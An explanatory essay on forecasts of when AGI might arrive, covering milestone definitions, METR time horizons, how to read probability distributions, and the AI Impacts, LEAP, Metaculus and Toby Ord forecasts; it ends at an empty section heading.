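# When AGI might arrive: forecasts as probability distributions, and the obstacles named by those who expect it later

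## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. Researchers have argued for decades about when it will arrive, and their dates differ widely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story of how superhuman AI might come about, cites the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as all predicting AGI within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 under one description, and by 2116 under another that means almost the same thing.

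Some of that distance is real disagreement about technology, and some appears only because forecasters predict different events or summarise a wide spread of dates as one number in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concluded that definitions explain part of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. These real disagreements are easier to see once the differences in definition and summary are accounted for.

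### Language models, compute and the time horizon

Most debate about AGI concerns language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train these models to predict text, then to answer questions, reason through problems and act, for instance by writing and running code.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Scaling means improving AI by giving the same kind of system more compute, data and training. Forecasters like to use compute because it depends on chips and money, which outsiders can track, and because the gains from scaling have so far followed fairly regular curves, though those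 curves may not lead all the way to AGI.

Ability is harder to measure. Forecasters rely most on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The independent evaluation group METR produces this measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

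METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long GPT-5 works alone, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. GPT-5's chance of success also varied between tasks of about that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

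The horizon estimates are also less precise than they look. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

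METR warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on checkable software tasks is good evidence of how models perform on such tasks, but a forecaster has to argue for anything beyond that.

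### Which event?

AGI has no agreed test, and some forecasters have largely stopped using the term. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses it only as a loose label for a set of more exact milestones, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines. Grace and colleagues, whose survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, avoided the term and used two milestones instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does use it, with a detailed definition that the institute wrote for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records a 2023 forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead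 author of *AI 2027*, gave in terms of remote jobs.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Ability or use? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Ability, though easily taken for use |
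| AGI (LEAP panel) | An AI on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Ability, at a price and on sale |
| 99% of remote jobs (Kokotajlo) | AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely | Ability |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did | Use |
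| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Ability, in one trade |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | AI can take over AI research itself | Ability, in one field |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Ability |

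The Automated Coder is the easiest of these to achieve, and a date for it is not a date for AGI. The Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must match top experts in nearly all mental work. Automating 99% of remote jobs is probably about as hard. The LEAP definition requires less skill, since the 90th percentile of a profession is well below its best people, but it adds a price cap and requires a product that customers can buy.

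High-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts words it, is the strictest of the ability milestones. It covers every task, including physical ones, except work that inherently calls for a human, such as jury service. Sarma and colleagues also list an older definition under the same name, which requires only that AI "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An AI could meet the older definition years before it met the AI Impacts one.

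The survey's median date for full automation of labour was about 70 years later than its median for high-level machine intelligence. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They had told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but some may have pictured employers actually replacing everyone. The occupation question also followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made respondents more cautious. Because the two questions produced such different answers, a date from either should be reported with the question's wording.

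The difference between ability and use matters outside surveys too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first appearance, perhaps inside one company, from its spread into widely used products and from its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the lag for AI may not be as long. But a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Transformative AI, like the economist's milestone, is defined by its effects, so it could come well after AGI, or before it if narrower systems change the economy enough.

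Forecasts also depend on assumptions. The survey question on high-level machine intelligence asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. Anyone who thinks such interruptions are fairly likely should expect the milestone later than forecast, even if they agree with all the forecast's technical judgments.

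### Reading the curve

Once the event and the assumptions are settled, the forecast is a set of probabilities spread over future dates. There are two common ways to draw it. A density curve is highest over the dates when arrival is most likely, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that AGI arrives between them. A cumulative curve starts near zero and rises, and its height at any date is the chance that AGI has arrived by then. Both curves contain the same information. If the cumulative curve levels off below 100%, the remainder is the chance that AGI never arrives.

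People don't have a full probability curve in their heads, so researchers have to build one. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves across people. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. The far end of a published curve may depend a good deal on those choices.

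Readers usually see the curve summarized as a single number. The median year is the one by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode, or most likely year, is where the density curve peaks. The 80% interval runs from the year when the cumulative chance reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

Forecast distributions for AGI are skewed right, with a peak in the near years and a long thin tail of late dates. The median and the mode therefore differ, and readers need to know which one a forecaster means. One reason for the skew is that AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive a century later than expected. Another is that an error about the pace of progress multiplies or divides the expected wait. For someone who expects AGI in eight years, progress at twice the expected speed would bring it four years early, and progress at half the speed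 would bring it eight years late.

In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The interval between his 10% and 90% dates extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it.

### One curve, three honest summaries

An invented example shows how much the choice of summary can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within 8 years and a 90% chance within 40, and is sure that it will come eventually. A convenient curve through those two points is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. Its spread, sigma, comes from the fact that the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies about 1.28 standard deviations above the middle:

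σ = ln(40 ÷ 8) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.26

The other summaries follow from standard formulas.

| Summary | Formula | Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8 ÷ 5 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Mode | 8 × e^(−σ²) | 1.7 | about 10% |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Mean | 8 × e^(σ²/2) | 17.6 | about 73% |
| 90th percentile | 8 × 5 | 40 | 90% |

Three people with exactly this forecast could honestly tell a journalist "about two years", "eight years" and "about eighteen years". The one who says two years is naming the peak of the curve, which is the most likely single year. That year, the second from now, has a probability of under 9%, so that forecaster is more than 90% sure that AGI will not arrive then.

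The possibility that AGI never arrives is a worse problem for the mean than the long tail. The short essay *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that giving this any chance at all makes the average date infinite or undefined. A forecaster can still take the mean over only the futures in which AGI arrives, but that is a different quantity and the forecaster has to say so. The essay suggests that most people who say "a two-year timeline" probably mean the median. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which makes timelines sound shorter.

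The median can remain useful when a forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives. If the invented forecaster gives that outcome a 10% chance and keeps the same curve for the other 90%, the median moves from 8 years to 9.5. The overall chance then reaches 50% when the original curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%.

Some published forecasts leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median year of 2050 is conditional on that happening. If one person held both views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40% (80% of 50%), and it would pass 50% some years later, but before 2065.

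The median also moves later as time passes without AGI. In the version of the forecast without "never", the forecaster gave a 29% chance that AGI would arrive within four years. If it doesn't, the remaining 71% becomes the whole distribution, and its median is 12.8 years after the original forecast, a further wait of 8.8 years. Someone who said "eight years" in 2026 would therefore say "nearly nine years" in 2030, and their median would have moved from 2034 to late 2038, although they had learned only that AGI had not arrived by 2030. If the forecaster had included the 10% chance of "never", the further wait would be about 11.5 years, and the chance of "never" would have risen to between 13% and 14%.

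A date that keeps moving later therefore doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. A single miss on an event given a 29% chance is very weak evidence against a forecast. It would be much stronger evidence if the forecaster had given 90% to those four years. Across many separate forecasts, events given a 29% chance should happen about 29% of the time.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is the best-known example of a forecast's mode, its single most likely year, being mistaken for a prediction. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and branches into two endings. Its authors wanted a story concrete enough for others to check, and accepted that this meant depicting "one of many possible futures". The title gives their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast*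 gave superhuman coding a "substantial chance" of arriving by 2027.

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecast. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". By the group's account, several articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, or with the date the new model gave when every setting was at its median value. That comparison would show a later date even if nobody had changed their mind. The Independent, one of the papers the group criticised, had quoted Kokotajlo's correction: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

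*AI 2027* is partly to blame for the confusion. A year in a title is hard to read as the peak of a wide curve, and the paper called its story a best guess and gave predictive accuracy as its goal. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. A note explaining the difference between mode and median appeared only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and the AI Futures Project later admitted that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

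On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The passing of nine months without AGI explains little of this. On the invented curve above, it would push the median back by less than five months, whereas each of theirs moved by two and a half years or more. Most of the shift came from the forecasters changing their views. The AI Futures Project attributed this mainly to changes in its own modelling, above all a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence about AI systems.

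## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites expect

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates come from two people who work on the same model. Several organisations instead publish combined forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people. Their median dates, all for events that resemble AGI, run from late 2030 to 2116. Part of that range reflects what people believe about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the organisations word the question and combine the answers.

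### Surveys of AI researchers

Academics have surveyed experts about when AGI might arrive for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median answer of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a 90% chance. It used the older and easier definition of the term, a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

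AI Impacts began its survey series in 2016 with 352 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2016, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for full automation of labour moved even further between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, and the obvious explanation is that they changed researchers' minds. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues checked and found no notable effect on the answers.

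The 2023 survey's early dates get less attention than its 50% date of 2047. The researchers' pooled answers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027 and, as Benjamin Todd pointed out in the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, 25% by 2032. For full automation of labour, the 10% date was 2037.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these respondents answered before AI companies released anything in 2025 or 2026, so neither survey is a reliable guide to what AI researchers think now.

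The 2023 survey also asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if there had been only half as much of some input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of compute would have slowed AI most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. They considered all five inputs important, including data and funding. This is weak evidence, though, because far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

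### From three answers to one curve

The curve that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. The group then averages the cumulative curves of all n respondents, year by year:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The pooled chance for 2047 is the simple average of the chances each researcher gave for that year. It does not mean that half of the researchers expect the milestone by then, and the typical researcher's median may be a different year.

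The early part of a pooled forecast depends heavily on the most bullish people in the sample, which matters when interpreting the 10% chance by 2027. Suppose one researcher gives AGI a 50% chance within 10 years and another gives it a 50% chance within 80, and each thinks the chance of AGI arriving in the next year stays the same until it arrives. The average of their curves reaches 50% after about 24 years, much earlier than the 45-year midpoint between their estimates. It reaches 10% in under 3 years, although the second researcher's curve alone would take 12.

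The choice of curve matters more for later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 20. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 90% after about 67 years, while a log-normal curve takes about 133. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts examines choices like this. AI Impacts does ask for a third point, which reduces the problem, but for half of its respondents the last point is usually only 50 years away. The 2116 forecast for full automation of labour was 93 years away. For those respondents, the curve beyond 50 years comes mostly from the gamma formula, so the 2116 forecast is much less reliable than the 2047 one.

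The averaged curves also hide the very wide range of individual forecasts. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers how much their views on the date of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot".

### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to one of two versions of its timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will arrive within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. A person with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either version.

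The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues got different forecasts from two wordings of the same question. Respondents who were asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put the 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away. Those who were asked for its probability by a given year put the 50% chance at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight. The second wording also produced later dates in the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate. Forecasts still shortened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both wordings combined.

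The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is larger still. It exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so it is not an accident of one sample. One possible cause, besides those given earlier, is that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans. But disruption seems unlikely to account for seven decades. More likely, many respondents had no firm view about dates this far off and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

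### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute put its two-part AGI question to the LEAP panel in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

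Multiplying the two parts gives the overall chance:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall (× 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the last two rows, so the overall median is near 2057. The superforecasters' figures give a 40% chance by 2047.

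These products are only approximate, because the same panellist may not give the median answer to both parts. For example, three panellists might give 95%, 80% and 40% for agreement before 2100, and 20%, 60% and 50% for agreement by 2050 if it happens before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three overall chances are 19%, 48% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying the medians is exact when the panellists surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems likely for most of the panel, so the estimate of 2057 is probably close.

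The LEAP and AI Impacts figures also measure different things. AI Impacts averages whole curves, so its result includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. LEAP's quartiles are median answers, so they mostly show how unsure a typical panellist is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each accounted for about half of the total variation. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 therefore leaves out a good part of the spread of expert opinion.

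The 2023 survey of researchers gave a 25% chance by 2032 of machines that do every task, including physical ones. LEAP's experts do not reach an overall 25% until about 2042, although they were asked two and a half years later about an easier event. Some of that gap is real difference of opinion, but some may arise because averaging curves, unlike taking medians, lets a confident minority pull the early dates forward.

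The same effect may show up within LEAP. In wave 8, the panellists also rated the impact AI will have by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave an average of 24% to an impact like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The total of 35% is noticeably higher than the roughly 20% for agreement on AGI by 2039. The two figures are compatible, since AI could change society that much without matching top professionals in every office job. But they would differ somewhat even if everyone thought the two events equally likely, because the 35% is a sum of averages and the 20% is a product of medians.

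### Asking when people will agree

LEAP asks its panellists when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist, partly because a vote gives the organisers something they can score. This approach caused a problem in the first wave, when panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. LEAP then reported these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who is certain that 30% will vote "rapid" gives the same answer as one whose best guess is 30%, and neither has stated how likely rapid progress is. The LEAP team changed the wording of its report but maintained that its main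 findings stood.

The AGI question avoids that mistake, because panellists give the probability that a majority will agree. But the date of that agreement may differ from the date AGI arrives, since people can disagree for years about whether a system meets a definition as demanding as LEAP's. One of LEAP's researchers reported that some panellists thought the "slow progress" scenario for 2030 had already happened in 2025, while a critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI. If opinions about present systems differ that much, a majority will probably agree only some time after the first qualifying system appears, which would make LEAP's dates somewhat late as forecasts of AGI itself. The dates could also be too early, if an impressive product persuaded a majority before any system met the definition.

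### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and it combines the forecasts into a running community estimate. Around mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the "first general AI system". The median was 8 November 2030, and the quartiles were 26 March 2028 and October 2036.

Metaculus never uses human jobs as its test. The question resolves when a single unified system meets four criteria:

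- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio files with it and try to unmask it as a machine.
- Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
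- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

"Unified" means, for instance, that the system can explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress as it builds the car. Language models now excel at exams and programming tests like these, so the date depends mainly on the Turing test and the robot. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to work as an accountant, while one that could do every office job in LEAP's definition might never meet the Metaculus criteria because it cannot handle small plastic parts.

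In late October 2025 the forecast had a median of June 2033 and quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. Metaculus displayed these figures beside an easier question posted by one of its users, Anthony (2020). By mid-2026 the lower quartile had moved earlier by less than seven months, the median by about two and a half years and the upper quartile by more than eight years. Forecasters mainly gave less probability to long delays, and were not much more confident that AGI would arrive in the next couple of years.

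The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't require a robot, and its median has fluctuated more. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the site's forecast in early 2020. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, and by mid-2026 the median was 3 September 2027.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the criteria of Metaculus's harder question and displays an expected year of 2036, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. Manifold's figure is a mean rather than a median like Metaculus's, so the forecasts differ by less than the six-year gap suggests. The Manifold market is also small, so its price deserves little weight.

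### Why the groups disagree

| Forecast | When people answered | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2032 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Autumn 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | After 2037 | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, overall | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2042 | About 2057 |
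| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | One system passes the four tests | March 2028 | November 2030 |

The last two rows differ partly because they forecast different events. LEAP's definition requires the skill of a strong professional in every office occupation, at a limited price, and then a vote. But groups also differ when they answer the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

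Expert forecasts depend on who counts as an expert. On LEAP's AGI question, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than experts, 2047 against 2050, so superforecasters are not always the more sceptical group. They also expected an AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. One likely reason is that most LEAP experts do not build AI. Of the 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists or staff at policy think tanks.

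People who build AI are also divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may be better informed, because they see systems that the public has not seen. But people who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to take a job at such a company, where they work with others who think the same. Twenty-five interviews cannot separate these explanations.

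The AI Impacts surveys reach far more people, but in 2023 only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts took precautions against a skewed sample. It mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, paid respondents, and compared them with people who had not replied. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys of this kind overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. But AI Impacts found one bias in the other direction. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others, and people with that background were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Correcting for that alone would have given a slightly earlier date. Metaculus has no invitation list, and people who choose to forecast AGI there are presumably more interested in it than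 most and probably expect it sooner.

Incentives also differ, though perhaps less than they appear to. Metaculus scores its forecasters and tracks their records, which gives them a reason to update when news arrives. AI Impacts pays people for their time, whatever they answer. But scoring gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about a date in the 2050s, because they will wait decades for the result. Forecasting skill is easiest to show on questions that resolve within a year or two, and it may not carry over to longer-range ones. Todd gave this as one reason for putting little weight on the long-range dates that superforecasters supplied in 2022. He argued that they had proved themselves on near-term politics and had also been badly wrong about compute.

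His other reason was that 2022 came before ChatGPT, and the date of asking may matter as much as anything else in the table. LEAP asked the same people one of its questions twice, nine months apart. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' expectation of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, and experts' rose by 0.20, though most individuals barely changed their answers. Even the spring 2026 answers soon looked dated. Experts then expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasts had also lagged behind progress over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind.

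Readers at the end of 2026 have some reason to expect a date earlier than LEAP's 2057. It is harder to say how much earlier, because underestimating progress on software benchmarks by a few months is little evidence of how long AI will take to match a good lawyer, nurse manager or architect at nearly everything they do at a desk.

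## The case for a wide spread of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks that most people should hold broad timelines, with real probability on both the next few years and dates several decades away, rather than choose between forecasts such as the median near 2057 from LEAP's experts and the 2030 median from Metaculus. Five years earlier, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had reached an even wider distribution using almost no information about AI itself.

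### Ord's two reasons

Ord's first reason is that informed people still disagree widely, even though nearly all of them have moved their dates earlier as AI improved. He contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that equally capable people who disagree see the matter more clearly, even though this happens about half the time between true equals.

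His second reason is that many experts also have wide curves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped substantially. Ord thinks a blend of the three would make a respectable forecast.

When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's curve for Top-Expert-Dominating AI peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided this curve by US presidential term. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

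| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Chance if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| The one after, 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | – |

The next term was the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. The split no longer reflects Kokotajlo's view. He began shifting to earlier dates two weeks after Ord's essay, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gave a 35% to 65% chance of the same milestone before 2028.

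Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The long tail is unusually heavy, since a log-normal curve with the same 10% and 50% points would reach 90% after about 48 years rather than 100.

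Some readers objected that Ord's definition covers milestones that might arrive years apart: an AI that could seize power, one that has left half of all people unemployable, and one that has doubled technological progress. Ord agreed, but he wants a date by which work on AI safety must be finished, and he knows of no precise milestone that marks it. A more precise one, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to that deadline. Its date would also depend heavily on how hard the last 1% of jobs turned out to be.

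In July, Toby Ord still gave 2038 as his median in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He added that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. The interview came four months before the evidence that changed Kokotajlo's forecast most.

### When disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord's first reason assumes that the people who disagree are peers. The 2018 debate *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts* covered when to defer to experts, how to identify them, and whether you are one yourself. These questions are harder than usual for AGI because nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across machine learning, economics, the history of technology and forecasting. Most people cannot judge all of that, so it is sensible for them to defer to a mixture of views.

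Readers who defer to several forecasters can still change how much weight they give each one. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gave a 60% chance to some event this year while the other gave it 10%. If the event happens, the weights should move from one-to-one to six-to-one in favour of the first. A reader who still averages the two equally after several such events is ignoring evidence. If experts have already shifted their published dates towards one another, averaging those dates also risks counting the same opinions twice and giving the popular view too much weight. One critic of Ord's essay said that, for this reason, they usually state something closer to the view they would hold without deferring to others. That critic gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring to others would widen their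 curve a little and move its median later, but hardly change what they think people should do.

The second reason is less general than the first. Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030 is a narrow forecast, and the width of other people's curves gives him no reason to change it. Two equally wide curves can also differ a lot about the next few years. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves room for dates after 2045 partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". Ord's curve reaches 10% only in about 2029. The two forecasts use different milestones, but a government that accepted "broad timelines" would still have to choose between very different estimates of near-term risk.

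The second reason also lost its best example when Kokotajlo changed his forecast, since a distribution that puts up to 65% on the next fourteen months is no longer very wide. The disagreement has continued. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were overreacting. In the same month Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI does far worse on real work than the forecasts assume.

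### A forecast that ignores the details of AI

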